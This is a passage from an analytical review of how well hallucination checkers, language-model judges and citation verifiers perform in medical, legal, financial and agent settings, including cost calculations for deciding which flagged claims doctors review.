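The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheap model from 2025 that also ran the assistant whose answers it checked. GPT-5 and o3 are stronger, yet they caught only 15% and 8% of the hallucinations in the mental health study, so a better model can't explain the result.

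The two judges used very different criteria. The mental health judge received a general definition of hallucination and a ten-point scale. The surgical judge followed a decision tree, checking first whether the question was within the assistant's remit, then whether the answer was accurate, safe and complete, and only then assigning a label. Two physicians had tested the assistant with 132 invented questions, compared the judge's labels with their own, and added rules for the cases where they differed. The prompt therefore specified how these physicians wanted the judge to treat an emergency symptom or a question about cost. It also included worked examples and passages from approved patient information.

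The task was also easier, because patients recovering from surgery ask a fairly limited range of questions and the hospital has approved answers to many of them. Some failures are obvious, such as when the assistant had no information to give. The physicians' labels and the judge's prompt followed the same rules, so high agreement shows that the judge applied those rules well, not that they cover everything that matters to a patient. As with VeriFact, the judge may miss errors that its own model tends to make.

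The best evidence that criteria matter comes from *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine*, a red-teaming study in which researchers deliberately tried to make models fail. The study used language-model judges for three tasks and tested versions of OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude.

| Task | GPT judge and physicians | GPT and Claude judges with each other |
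|---|---|---|
| Did the answer reveal private patient information? | 93.0% agreement | kappa 0.905 |
| Did the answer meet criteria that physicians had written for the question? | 95.9% agreement | kappa 0.844 |

The third task was to detect hallucinations in 260 answers, about half of which contained them. The GPT detector agreed with the physicians' labels on 81.9% of answers, a kappa of 0.638. The Claude detector's kappa was 0.369, which corresponds to about 68% agreement on a balanced set. The choice of model therefore made little difference when the question was specific, but a large difference when the judge had to decide for itself what was false. The researchers had built the detector around GPT models, so Claude may have been at a disadvantage. As with CHECK's classifier, the good and bad answers also came from different sources, so a detector could have distinguished some of them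 by style alone.

Longer instructions are not always better, though. Borisov and colleagues found that describing every point on the rating scale in the prompt was not the best overall setting for any of their six judges. One judge rated the completeness of the same summary 3 out of 4, 4 out of 5, 6 out of 7 and then 4 out of 10, while listing the same shortcomings each time. Even when the prompt describes seven grades of relevance, the judge still has to choose between similar grades. Splitting a judgment into questions with definite answers, as the surgical decision tree does, seems to work better. Examples can also help: on a public set of mental health conversations, eight labelled examples raised a GPT-5 judge's F1 for hallucinations from 0.230 to 0.516, although that is still below the score for flagging everything.

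Explicit criteria also do not guarantee agreement about harm. *MHSafeEval* (2026) tested a judge that rates counsellors' replies for severity from 1 to 5. It caught 91.5% to 95.2% of the replies that experts considered harmful, but its kappa with the experts was only 0.327 to 0.387. These figures imply that most of the sample was harmful and that the judge also flagged most of the harmless replies. A judge of replies to people with symptoms of psychosis looked more promising in *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026). Clinicians helped write its criteria, but the people it agreed with were not clinicians.

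*Artificial Authority*, a review of language-model judges in healthcare, also found that judges tend to match clinicians on scientific consensus and internal consistency but do worse on empathy and on how harmful an answer is. Collaco and colleagues cite a study of questions from community health workers in which the best judge matched clinicians on only four of 11 criteria. A hospital would have to test a judge on each criterion it cares about, because a good average can hide a bad result on the most important one.

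### Criteria that nobody has written down

Suppose the man in the drug X example had never had pancreatitis and had healthy kidneys. His doctor might still hesitate to prescribe the drug because he lives alone and often misses appointments. The guideline doesn't mention these factors, and the doctor may never have put the concern into words. If a language model calls the man a good candidate for the drug, an extraction-based checker can only return "not addressed", and a whole-answer judge has to guess what this doctor would think.

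Kovalerchuk and Fegley (2025), in *LLM Enhancement with Domain Expert Mental Model to Reduce LLM Hallucination*, argue that better search can't supply the missing knowledge because no document contains it, and propose getting it from a domain expert. With a language model's help, the expert lists the factors that matter and phrases each as a yes-or-no question, so that "yes" always counts in favour. The expert then judges some combinations of answers, and the software works out the rest.

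For drug X, the factors might be whether the kidney test is recent, whether the patient will come to follow-up appointments, and whether other drugs have failed. Three yes-or-no factors give eight combinations. Suppose the doctor would refuse the drug to a patient who won't come back, even if the test is recent and other drugs have failed. The doctor would then refuse it to every other patient who won't come back, since the other two factors can't be more favorable. That one answer settles four of the eight combinations. This saving matters because 20 factors give more than a million combinations. Grouping related factors under broader questions can also let the expert consider details only when they could change the decision.

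The method works only if improving one factor never makes the decision worse. Many medical measurements don't meet this condition. Blood pressure, for example, can be too high or too low, so the expert would have to ask whether it is within a safe range. The paper also calculates that a model guessing at an expert's criteria could miss nearly all the cases the expert would accept and still look accurate overall. If the expert would accept only one of 1,000 combinations and the model accepts only a different one, they disagree on just two, but the model has missed the only combination the expert would accept. The paper shows that this is mathematically possible but does not measure how often it happens in practice.

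Choosing which expert to ask is a harder problem, because experts disagree with one another. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 AI-written replies about mental health on eight factors, using a rubric they had practised with. They disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, where one might expect the rules to be clearest, and least about attention deficit disorder. Interviews showed that each psychiatrist had a consistent approach, but they differed on how much risk to accept and how directive a reply should be, so averaging their scores would produce a standard that none of them holds.

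Some disagreement has a simpler cause, which is missing information. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) analyses physicians' verdicts on answers to realistic medical questions. Physicians were more than twice as likely to disagree when the case lacked information that someone could have asked for, while real medical uncertainty made no difference. Differences between individual physicians were also small, unlike among the psychiatrists, perhaps because these physicians were applying specific written criteria. But missing information explained only about 3% of the variation, most of which remains unexplained.

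The work on the surgical judge's 132 test questions was a modest, practical version of what Kovalerchuk and Fegley propose. Each time the judge and the physicians disagreed, the physicians had to work out why and write down a rule. A mental health service could do the same, but on self-harm it might end up with three sets of rules. It would then have to choose one or have the checker report that a reply meets one psychiatrist's standard but not another's.

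## Tests in law, finance, technical assessment and agent decisions

Outside medicine, a checker can often use a more definite reference, such as a court opinion to verify a quotation or a company's annual report to verify its revenue. But expert labels are scarcer. In more than half of the tests below, researchers planted the errors, and specialists often reviewed only a sample of the labels.

### Three checks on a legal citation

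American lawyers support an argument by citing earlier cases, usually with a page number and sometimes with a quotation. A checker can test three things about each citation, and in principle they get harder:

1. The case exists. A database lookup is usually enough.
2. The quotation is accurate. The checker needs the full text of the opinion.
3. The case supports the argument. The checker has to understand both the opinion and the sentence that cites it.

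*Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) counts more than 1,000 court filings with fabricated citations. A brief that cites only real cases can also mislead a court if it misquotes them. Briefs from a Maryland firm misquoted cases that its lawyers said they had researched in Westlaw, a commercial legal database. The lawyers told the judge that an AI editing tool had then introduced errors into the briefs (The Daily Record, *As AI hallucinations hit court filings*). Another real filing, described in *Is this Citation on Point?* (Verma, 2026), cites *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg* correctly but quotes a sentence that isn't in the opinion.

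Liu and colleagues built a benchmark called LePhantomCite that covers all three checks. It has 1,000 excerpts from appeal briefs filed before 2022, and the researchers planted errors in half of them. Another 300 entries are statements of a case's holding (the rule it decided) by older language models, which the researchers verified by hand in Westlaw. The checker is an agent, meaning a language model that chooses its own next step. It has up to 30 steps to look up the citations in an excerpt, either on the web or in CourtListener, a free database of court opinions. These are the results with GPT-5:

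| Error | How the researchers made it | Share caught |
|---|---|---|
| The case does not exist | Invented a citation | Over 80% |
| The name and the citation belong to different cases | Swapped one of them | Over 80% |
| Misquotation | Replaced one or two words with synonyms | 95.2% |
| Misstated holding | Changed its meaning, or used a language model's wrong version | 83.2% |
| Wrong page | Moved the page number within the same opinion | 52.8% |

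Misquotations are easy to detect once the agent has the opinion, because it only has to compare words. Wrong page numbers are hard to detect, partly because about a fifth of the opinions the agents retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers, which are often available only in commercial databases. The figure for misstated holdings may overstate the agents' ability, since 258 of the 300 model-written holdings are wrong and an agent that marked all of them wrong would do well.

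Overall, the GPT-5 agent caught 84.4% of the errors, compared with 58.2% for GPT-5 without search. But only 40.8% of the agent's flags were correct, or about three false flags for every two correct ones. Claude Opus 4.8, running in Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, had higher precision (76.1%) but lower recall (62.8%) than the GPT-5 agent.

Some of the false flags came from gaps in CourtListener, the free database. The test set includes 132 correct citations that CourtListener doesn't recognize. GPT-5 flagged a quarter of these and Gemini 2.5 Flash, a weaker model, flagged two thirds, treating citations missing from the database as nonexistent. People without a lawyer are the least likely to have access to Westlaw, so they would get the worst checking. But the agents also found more than ten citation mistakes that the original lawyers had made.

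Real briefs would be harder to check than these excerpts, which contain a median of two citations. The longest brief the researchers collected has more than 1,000. Running out of steps caused 37% of GPT-5's misses on fabricated cases, mismatched names and misquotations.

#### When the checker has the right page

Missing page numbers can't explain the errors in Verma's study, because the judge there receives the text of the cited page. It also receives the paragraph with the citation, and it must answer yes or no to whether the one supports the other. Verma started from real citations and changed them in one of three ways: replacing the case with an unrelated one, replacing it with another case from the same document, or changing only the page number. An example of the last is a citation for the rule that a person must receive notice, which now points to a page about remedies. These are some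 of the results for citations in court opinions:

| Judge | Unrelated case caught | Case from the same document caught | Wrong page caught | Valid citations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 with reasoning | 99.8% | 90.3% | 59.8% | 13.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.7% | 88.5% | 56.3% | 11.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.2% | 81.2% | 36.5% | 4.1% |
| GPT-4o | 99.8% | 91.6% | 60.6% | 34.9% |

When the models missed a wrong page, it was usually because the page was on the same topic. Adding an instruction to verify support on the cited page itself raised recall on wrong pages by 10 to 28 points but also produced more false flags. Results were better on lawyers' briefs, where Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 82.7% of wrong pages and wrongly flagged 11.9% of valid citations. All of these models are older than the current leaders.

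If a lawyer's brief had 100 citations and five gave the wrong page, GPT-5.4 with reasoning would catch three of the five and wrongly flag about 12 correct citations, assuming the same rates as for court opinions.

The labels came from the alterations, so Verma asked three legal analysts with litigation experience to check a sample of 23 citations from each of the two sources. The analysts' labels matched the intended ones 88% of the time for court opinions and 84% for briefs. Some of the disagreement may be reasonable, because an opinion can discuss the same point over several pages, so the "wrong" page may also support the argument. If so, the language-model judges' scores slightly understate their accuracy.

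The Mellea Legal Requirements Checker, which Georgia Tech announced in October 2026, performs the first and third checks. It extracts the case citations from a document, verifies that each is authentic and tests whether it supports the text. According to Georgia Tech's *Researchers Create Tool to Detect AI-Hallucinated Legal Citations* (2026), the team tried the tool on 26 court filings with falsified citations, and it took about eight minutes per document. The announcement describes the tool as accurate but gives no detection rate or false-alarm rate, so it can't yet be compared with the systems above. The tool can work with small models that run on a laptop, which could matter to lawyers with confidential drafts.

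### A checklist for Chinese law

Legal advice can contain errors other than wrong citations. *LexAgentHallu* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, September 2026) tests agents on 3,414 questions about Chinese law and checks for 27 types of error. Most are legal, such as citing the wrong paragraph of a statute, leaving out an exception or getting a deadline wrong. The others are mistakes in the agent's intermediate steps, such as misreading a search result.

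Annotators with legal training wrote the reference answer to each question or verified it against statutes and legal doctrine. Claude Sonnet 4.6 uses the question and this answer to draft a checklist in which each item names one type of legal error, and legal experts correct the checklist. A language-model judge then reads everything the agent did, including its searches and intermediate reasoning, and decides whether each error is present. The judge works through seven separate prompts, one for each family of errors, so it never has to consider all 27 types at once. This resembles the decision tree that helped the surgical judge.

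Two annotators spent 170 to 250 hours in total on the work, or three to four and a half minutes per question. That seems very quick, given that DeepFact's specialists spent about 25 minutes on each claim in a research report.

To test the judge, three qualified legal experts independently labelled 1,395 of its decisions. The judge agreed with the experts on 86.9%, while the experts agreed with one another on 95.1%. Neither figure is corrected for chance agreement. Elsewhere in the study, the judge found about 30% of the legal errors it looked for in an answer. If both the judge and the experts marked 30% of the sampled decisions as errors, chance agreement would be 58%, giving a kappa of about 0.69 for the judge and 0.88 for the experts. The judge would then be useful but clearly worse than another lawyer.

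The study's main results depend heavily on how often the judge raises false alarms. Even for the best agent, Gemini 3.1 Pro, the judge flagged at least one hallucination in 89% of attempts. Some of those attempts may contain only a false flag, and that risk grows with the length of the checklist, just as it grows with the number of claims in an answer. The questions were also unusually hard, because the researchers kept multiple-choice-style questions only if six other models had failed them on every attempt.

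When an agent's final answer was correct, the judge still flagged at least one legal error in the agent's reasoning 68% of the time on average. The same caution applies here, because some of these flags must be false alarms. Probably not all of them are, so a lawyer who borrows the reasoning along with the answer could support a correct conclusion with a bad argument.

### Figures that a checker has to calculate

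Financial answers pose a problem that guidelines rarely do, because the correct figure may not appear anywhere in the reference. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *FinGround*, give the example of an answer claiming that a company's operating margin improved by 3.2 percentage points. (Operating margin is operating income divided by revenue.) The filing has operating income of $12.1 billion on revenue of $52.3 billion in 2023, and $10.8 billion on $49.1 billion in 2022. The checker must find all four numbers and calculate:

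12.1 / 52.3 − 10.8 / 49.1 = 23.1% − 22.0% = 1.1 percentage points

A verifier that only compares the claim with similar passages has no 1.1 to find.

FinGround is an extraction-based checker for filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). It sorts claims into six types and checks each differently. For a stated figure, it matches the value, unit, period and company with a cell in a table. For a calculated figure, it picks a formula from a library of 47, takes the inputs from the tables and recalculates the result, allowing a 0.5% difference for rounding. A small model trained on GPT-4o's labels assigns the verdicts.

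Three finance experts labelled the claims in 1,200 answers by GPT-4o and GPT-3.5, with a kappa of 0.83. The FinGround paper reports F1 scores on this set of 91.4% for FinGround, 76.7% for FActScore and 72.8% for SelfCheckGPT. But one passage describes the 91.4% as agreement with GPT-4o's labels instead of the experts'. The safer figure is 90.8%, from 200 answers that three experts labelled without seeing GPT-4o's verdicts.

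The recalculation seems to help. On 200 calculated figures, FActScore's general method missed 43% of the errors and FinGround missed none. FinGround's F1 on calculated figures across the whole test set was 90.2%, so those 200 were probably easier than average.

FinGround's main weakness is near misses. Its recall fell to 71.4% on 50 false values that were within 5% of the true one. Stricter numerical limits caught 89% of the near misses but raised the false-positive rate by 8.3 percentage points. About half of the false positives came from hedged language, such as "approximately". Another third involved restated figures, where a company has published a corrected number and the filings contain both versions. The checker must be able to identify the current version, as with old editions of a guideline.

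FinGround also rewrites the claims it rejects. In the operating margin example, it changed 3.2 to 1.2, which is closer but still wrong. The researchers found that 4.1% of 300 rewritten claims contained a new error.

In a four-week trial, 24 analysts at one firm used the system for 1,847 queries and reported 27 errors that it had missed. Fifteen of these involved calculated figures whose inputs the search had not retrieved, so a correct formula is not enough. The system may have missed many more errors, since the analysts could report only the ones they noticed. They strongly preferred citations to a particular table cell, which let them verify a figure in seconds.

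Other financial benchmarks have different limits. *FAITH* (2025), which takes numerical claims from the annual reports of S&P 500 companies, relied on a language model to label which claims were answerable. Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Binary Detection*, analysed 15,443 pairs of answers from PHANTOM, a benchmark of questions about SEC filings, and found that the hallucinated answers were more than twice as long as the faithful ones. A detector could therefore do well on PHANTOM by flagging long answers without checking them against the filing.

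### Damage reports on medical devices

In Germany, insurers and courts commission sworn expert witnesses to write reports on damaged medical devices. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of LLM Outputs for Data-Sensitive Domains* (Sigloch and Benzmüller, 2026) describes HAIMEDA, a system that helps write these reports, which the two researchers built with one such expert. Because the case files are confidential, a small language model on a local computer writes the text. The reference for checking the text is the case information that the expert supplies.

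Before the model writes the report, HAIMEDA uses logical rules to test whether the expert has entered the required information. Afterwards, it compares the report with that information, using a different method for each type of content. It doesn't use a language-model judge at either stage.

| Type of content | Method | Invented content detected | Missing content detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required information, before writing | Logical rules | Not applicable | 100% |
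| Dates, numbers and identifiers | Pattern matching | 83% | 90% |
| Key phrases | Semantic rules | 76% | 90% |
| Whole statements | Text similarity | 72% | 65% |

Pattern matching works well for details that a tired reader would overlook. In one of the paper's examples, the serial number BF-1HTJ0 ends with a zero in the source but with the letter O in the report. The system flags this difference, but it accepts 03.11.2024 as equivalent to 2024-11-03.

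Whole statements are harder because a false one can closely resemble a true one. "The pump failed after fluid entered the housing" and "the pump failed before fluid entered the housing" share nearly all their words but could lead an insurer to opposite decisions. The model had also learned stock phrases from 899 old reports, and it sometimes used one that suited the type of chapter but not the case.

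HAIMEDA can look for omissions because the expert's information is effectively the list of required content that most checkers lack.

The detection rates come from 100 test runs for each component, in which the researchers planted errors or removed facts. People labelled the results against the source documents. If each run tested one error, the rates for invented content have margins of error of about seven to nine points, so the ranking of the three methods is uncertain. More seriously, the paper doesn't report how many of the correct statements in the tests were flagged, so the system's false-alarm rate is unknown.

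The expert also timed three reports written with HAIMEDA and three without it. Writing time fell by half and total time by 30%, but the final review took twice as long.

### Actions have no sentence to extract

Suppose the language model in the drug X example could place orders itself and clicked "confirm" on a prescription. A click is neither true nor false, so an extractor has no claim to pass to the verifier. Whether the click is a mistake depends on the agent's instructions, its previous actions and what is on the screen, which might still be the previous patient's record.

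*MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) defines a hallucinated action as one that conflicts with any of these three things. In its main example, an agent has to send new login details to two colleagues, Mike and Mark. It messages Mike and tries to open a chat with Mark, but the click fails and Mike's chat stays on the screen. The agent assumes the click worked and sends Mark's password to Mike. The researchers distinguish this from an ordinary mistake, such as choosing the wrong menu in unfamiliar software, because the agent had the correct information in front of it.

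Such errors are difficult to study because an agent may act differently each time it runs. The researchers therefore test it on snapshots:

1. They run agents on tasks that are likely to cause trouble, such as filling in a field that doesn't exist.
2. They select the moments at which an agent could hallucinate but has enough information to act correctly.
3. They save everything the agent had at that moment, including its instructions, its history and the contents of the screen.
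4. OpenAI's o4-mini creates variations, for example by changing a colleague's question.
5. Each model under test receives the same snapshot and chooses the next action.

Another copy of o4-mini judges the result. Its prompt describes the type of trap in the snapshot, and it labels the action faithful, incomplete or hallucinated. It also reads the reasoning that the agent wrote before acting, which partly makes up for the lack of a statement to check in the action itself. If the agent writes that Mark's chat is now open, the judge can compare that statement with the screen. The judge would have much less to check if the agent acted without explanation.

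The researchers compared three judges with human labels on 160 samples:

| Judge | Same label as the human annotators | Hallucinated actions recognized |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 75.6% | 78.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 76.9% | 89.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 76.9% | 80.6% |

The benchmark's judge is therefore the weakest of the three, although the differences are small except for Claude's lead on hallucinated actions. The table doesn't show how often each judge rejected a good action. With random sampling, o4-mini also matched its own original verdict only 82% to 85% of the time. Most of the models in the study, all from 2024 and 2025, hallucinated on about 30% to 44% of the snapshots. A judge this unreliable can show that hallucination is common, but not which of two models is better when their rates differ by only a few points.

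A snapshot also covers only one step, so it shows that the agent would send the password to the wrong person but not whether the agent would then notice the mistake and warn someone.

### Signed records of what an agent did

Agents also make statements about their own actions, such as "I searched the record and found no history of pancreatitis". Evidence for these can be much firmer than a judge's opinion. Basu (2026), in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, presents NabaOS, a system that keeps a signed receipt for every tool an agent uses. It works like this:

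1. The language model asks for a tool, such as a search of the patient's record.
2. Separate software runs the search and writes a receipt with the tool's name, the time, the number of results and some key facts. The receipt also contains hashes, which are short codes that change if anyone alters the input or output.
3. The software signs the receipt with a secret key. The model never has the key, so it can't forge a receipt for a search that did not happen.
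4. The model writes its answer and labels each claim as a tool result, an inference, an outside source, a finding of absence or an unsupported statement. It also gives the number of the relevant receipt.
5. The checker compares each claim with its receipt.

Basu tested the system on simulated answers in four languages, 1,200 with planted errors and 600 without. Three annotators labelled the claims, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.87. The examples below show what each type of error might look like in the drug X case.

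| Planted error | Invented example | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| A tool call that never happened | The agent reports checking the guideline but ran no search | 94.2% |
| False absence | It reports no pancreatitis, but the search found an episode | 91.3% |
| Wrong fact | It gives a limit of 30, but the search returned 45 | 89.1% |
| Wrong count | It reports five kidney tests, but the search found three | 87.6% |
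| Inference presented as fact | It states that metformin caused side effects, but the record shows only that the prescription ended | 82.3% |
| A source it never opened | It cites a web page that it did not visit | 78.4% |

The paper's headline detection rate is 91%, but the average across its six equal-sized groups is 87%. The false-positive rate was 4%, and checking took about 12 milliseconds per answer. Methods that examined only the text or asked the model again detected 35% to 68% of the errors. This comparison favours NabaOS, because most of the planted errors involve details that a receipt records. Looking up a receipt should catch every invented tool call, so it is odd that about 6% were missed.

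The published design also has a small gap. The signature covers the hashes, the tool's name and the time, but not the number of results or the key facts, which the checker relies on most. Someone with access to the stored receipts could change these without invalidating the signature. Signing them too would be an easy fix.

Other limits are harder to remove. Separating inferences from facts depends partly on the model labelling its own claims honestly, and models omitted the labels between 8% and 15% of the time. A receipt can't show that the tool returned wrong data, that the model paraphrased correct data misleadingly, or that it reasoned badly from that data. In the drug X example, a receipt would confirm the filtration rate of 41 but not show that the figure is out of date or that the conclusion about the man's kidneys doesn't follow.

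Receipts also can't show whether an action was appropriate. If the agent orders drug X, the receipt proves that the order went through and when. The receipt is the same whether or not the patient should have the drug, so someone still has to make that judgment.

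## Acting on the flags

When a checker flags a claim, the system can show the flag to the doctor, withhold the claim, rewrite it or send it to an expert. For the wrong limit of 30 in the drug X answer, the options look like this:

| Action | What the doctor gets | What happens if the flag is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Show the flag | The answer, with "30" marked and the guideline's line quoted | The doctor loses a minute or two and may take the next flag less seriously |
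| Withhold the claim or the answer | No limit, or no answer | The doctor loses correct advice |
| Rewrite the claim | An answer with a limit of 45 | A correct claim may become false without the doctor knowing |
| Send it to an expert | Nothing until the expert replies | The doctor waits and the expert's time is wasted |

The best choice also depends on the verdict. The system can use the guideline to rewrite the contradicted limit, but it has no evidence for rewriting the unaddressed metformin claim. If it deletes that claim, the doctor loses a reminder to ask the patient. Withholding the whole answer also carries a risk, because the doctor still has to decide about drug X, perhaps from memory.

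### Setting the threshold

The cutoff for whole-answer judges given earlier, *F*/(*F* + *M*), counts a cost for false alarms but none for correct flags. A doctor who checks every flag spends time on the correct ones too. Let *C* be the cost of checking a claim, *M* the cost of missing an error, and *p* the probability that the claim is false. Showing the claim costs *C*, and letting it through costs *pM* on average, so the system should show it when

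*p* > *C* / *M*

This assumes that the doctor recognizes every error the system flags. If the doctor recognizes only a share *c* of them, the cutoff rises to *C*/(*cM*).

The flags in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* make a good example, because the number of search settings that flagged a claim was a rough guide to whether it was really a hallucination:

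| Settings that flagged the claim | Different claims | True hallucinations | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 50 | 13 | 26% |
| Two | 35 | 8 | 23% |
| Three | 20 | 7 | 35% |
| All four | 55 | 31 | 56% |

Suppose a doctor needs two minutes to check a claim. To keep everything in one unit, suppose also that a missed minor error wastes five minutes later on, and that a missed serious one wastes an hour, for example through an unnecessary test and a second appointment. The total cost in minutes is then:

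| Claims shown to the doctor | Time spent checking | Errors missed | Total if errors are minor | Total if errors are serious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 160 | 320 | 0 | 320 | 320 |
| The 75 flagged in three or four settings | 150 | 21 | 255 | 1,410 |
| The 55 flagged in all four | 110 | 28 | 250 | 1,790 |
| None | 0 | 59 | 295 | 3,540 |

For minor errors, the cutoff is 2/5, or 40%. Only the claims flagged in all four settings are above it, and showing only those does minimize the total loss. For serious errors, the cutoff is 2/60, or 3.3%, so the doctor should see every flag.

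The second cutoff is also very close to the study's estimate that 3.2% of accepted claims were wrong. If errors did slightly more harm, it would be worth checking every claim in every answer, and the checker would save no time. A wrong prescription can easily do more harm than an hour's lost work. A hospital with limited time would therefore do better to rank claims than to rely on a fixed cutoff. It could multiply each claim's probability of being false by the harm the error would do, and have doctors start at the top of the list. In the drug X answer, the claim about the limit would rank well above the metformin claim, because only the limit changes the decision.

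False alarms also make doctors pay less attention to later flags, an effect the table leaves out. Suppose that showing all 160 claims, nearly two thirds of them false alarms, leads the doctor to overlook half the errors. The total for serious errors would then be 320 + 29.5 × 60, or 2,090 minutes, which is worse than showing only the 55 strongest flags to a doctor who reads them properly. Nobody has measured how quickly doctors' attention declines with hallucination checkers.

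Automatic rewriting removes more errors than it creates when *p*, the probability that a flagged claim is false, is above *h*/(*r* + *h*), where *r* is the share of false claims it fixes and *h* is the share of correct claims it spoils. In the cardiology audit, *r* was 64% and *h* was 20%, which gives a cutoff of about 24%. Claims flagged in only one or two settings were false 25% of the time. If *r* and *h* are the same for these claims, rewriting them does about as much harm as good, and it would be better to show them to the doctor or leave them alone.

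### Sending only disputed claims to an expert

A hospital can't have an expert review every claim that a checker accepts, but it can use a second model to flag the ones that look doubtful. Masimov and colleagues tested this on 300 accepted claims. Their second judge, GPT-5.4, disputed 11 of them. An internist blindly reviewed 100 of the claims, consisting of all 11 disputed ones and 89 chosen at random from the other 289.

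| | Disputed | Undisputed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted claims | 11 | 289 | 300 |
| Reviewed by the internist | 11 | 89 | 100 |
| Found to be wrong | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Error rate | 27.3% | 2.2% | |
| Estimated errors among all 300 | 3 | 289 × 2/89 = 6.5 | 9.5 |

Three of the five errors the internist found were in disputed claims, which makes it look as if reviewing only those would catch 60% of errors. But the internist saw every disputed claim and less than a third of the others, so each error among the undisputed claims represents about 3.25 errors. The share of errors that an expert would find by reviewing only the disputed claims is therefore

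3 / (3 + 6.5) = 32%

The paper suggests that using both models could catch most of the remaining errors, which is too optimistic if only disputed claims go to the expert. GPT-5.4 also labelled one of the two other errors "unverifiable", which did not count as a dispute. Sending accepted claims with that label to the expert as well would raise the estimate to (3 + 3.25)/9.5, or about two thirds. The extra work would depend on how many such claims there are, which the paper does not report.

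Even a third of the errors is a good return for so little work. Applying the same rates to all 14,274 accepted claims in the study, at two minutes a claim, gives these estimates:

| Claims the expert reviews | Number of claims | Errors found | Minutes per error found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disputed claims | 523 | 143 | 7 |
| The same number, chosen at random | 523 | 17 | 63 |
| Undisputed claims | 13,751 | 309 | 89 |

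There is about one disputed claim for every four answers. If catching an error is worth an hour of the expert's time, the expert should review only the disputed claims, because finding an error among the rest takes 89 minutes. The second judge costs about five cents for an answer of typical length, based on the study's spending of $6.34 on 906 judgments.

These figures are based on five errors and one internist. The 95% confidence interval for the error rate among undisputed claims runs from 0.6% to 7.8%, so even if the rate for disputed claims is correct, reviewing those claims could find anywhere from 12% to 63% of the errors. The judge, GPT-5.4, also wrote the original answers, so a judge from another company might do better. According to the paper, its proposed simple check of numbers and recommendation verbs would have caught four of the five errors.

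### More trust, but in which answers?

All these calculations assume that doctors respond sensibly to what the checker shows them. The largest trial of claim-by-claim checking measured how much clinicians trust the result, which is slightly different. Adams, Marx and colleagues (2026), in *Atomic Fact-Checking Increases Clinician Trust in Large Language Model Recommendations*, randomized 356 clinicians, who gave 7,476 ratings, an average of 21 each. The trial compared ordinary ways of explaining AI recommendations for cancer treatment with a display that split each recommendation into claims and linked every claim to a guideline.

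Claim-by-claim checking raised the share of clinicians expressing trust from 26.9% to 66.5%. Average trust rose by nearly one standard deviation (Cohen's d = 0.94), compared with 0.25 to 0.50 standard deviations for more traditional forms of transparency.

Greater trust helps patients only if clinicians place it in the right recommendations. The trial's abstract does not state whether any recommendations were wrong or report how accurate the clinicians' decisions were. Vladika and colleagues, who developed the Munich fact-checking system, cite the trial as evidence of greater trust but not of better decisions. So it is unclear whether the clinicians became better at telling good advice from bad or just more trusting.

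Suppose that 10 of 100 recommendations are wrong and that trust rises by the same amount for all of them:

| | Trusted before | Trusted after |
|---|---|---|
| 90 good recommendations | 24 | 60 |
| 10 wrong recommendations | 3 | 7 |

Clinicians would then trust about 36 more good recommendations and four more wrong ones. That is a net benefit unless trusting a wrong recommendation does more than nine times as much harm as trusting a good one does good. If clinicians had been ignoring many good recommendations, 26.9% trust was too low, and the increase is welcome. But a checker should be able to do better by raising trust in good recommendations and lowering it in wrong ones.

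Vanderbilt University's *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence assisted decision making in medicine* (2026) summarizes a review of 45 studies. The review found that explanations can increase clinicians' trust but may also make them too trusting of incorrect recommendations. Developers still often treat trust as a goal in itself. *Enhancing clinicians' trust in large language models via transparent source attribution* (2026), for instance, describes a randomized evaluation of UroBot, a urology chatbot that gives references and previews of its sources.

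### When a citation supports the wrong answer

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, measured decisions instead of trust. They built CORA, a system that searches guidelines and a textbook and answers dermatology questions with citations. Forty-six physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They first answered each question alone, then saw CORA's answer and the cited passages, judged whether each passage supported the answer, and finally kept or changed their original choice.

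The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Of 736 decisions, 110 changed from wrong to right and 23 from right to wrong. CORA was therefore a net benefit unless a new error does nearly five times as much harm as a correction does good.

The citations were informative on the whole. CORA was right on 92.9% of the questions where most of the physicians thought that at least one passage supported its answer, and on 65.8% of the rest. The trouble came when a passage seemed to support a wrong answer:

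| | A citation seemed to support CORA | No citation seemed to |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right: share who switched to the right answer | 76.9% (93 of 121) | 34.0% (17 of 50) |
| Physician right, CORA wrong: share who kept the right answer | 34.8% (8 of 23) | 92.0% (23 of 25) |

The physicians gave up a correct answer in 15 of 23 cases when a citation seemed to support CORA's wrong one, but almost never when no citation did. Chanda and colleagues think the cited passages were often about the right disease or drug but lacked the evidence to settle the question.

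The second row covers only 48 decisions, but the difference is too large to be chance. Its cause is less certain. The physicians judged the citations after seeing CORA's answer, so those who already found the answer convincing may have read the passages more generously. The study also had no group that saw answers without citations. Some of the overall gain in accuracy may have come from looking at the question a second time.

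A claim-by-claim checker could cause the same problem. If it links every claim it accepts to a guideline passage, the wrong claims it accepts will also come with a passage that looks like support. In the drug X case, a doctor who remembered a limit of 45 might question an unsourced limit of 30, but would probably accept it if it came with a quotation from an old edition of the guideline. A checker might be safer if it marked only doubtful claims, or showed the guideline's date and edition next to each quotation.

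### Can doctors learn to resist bad advice?

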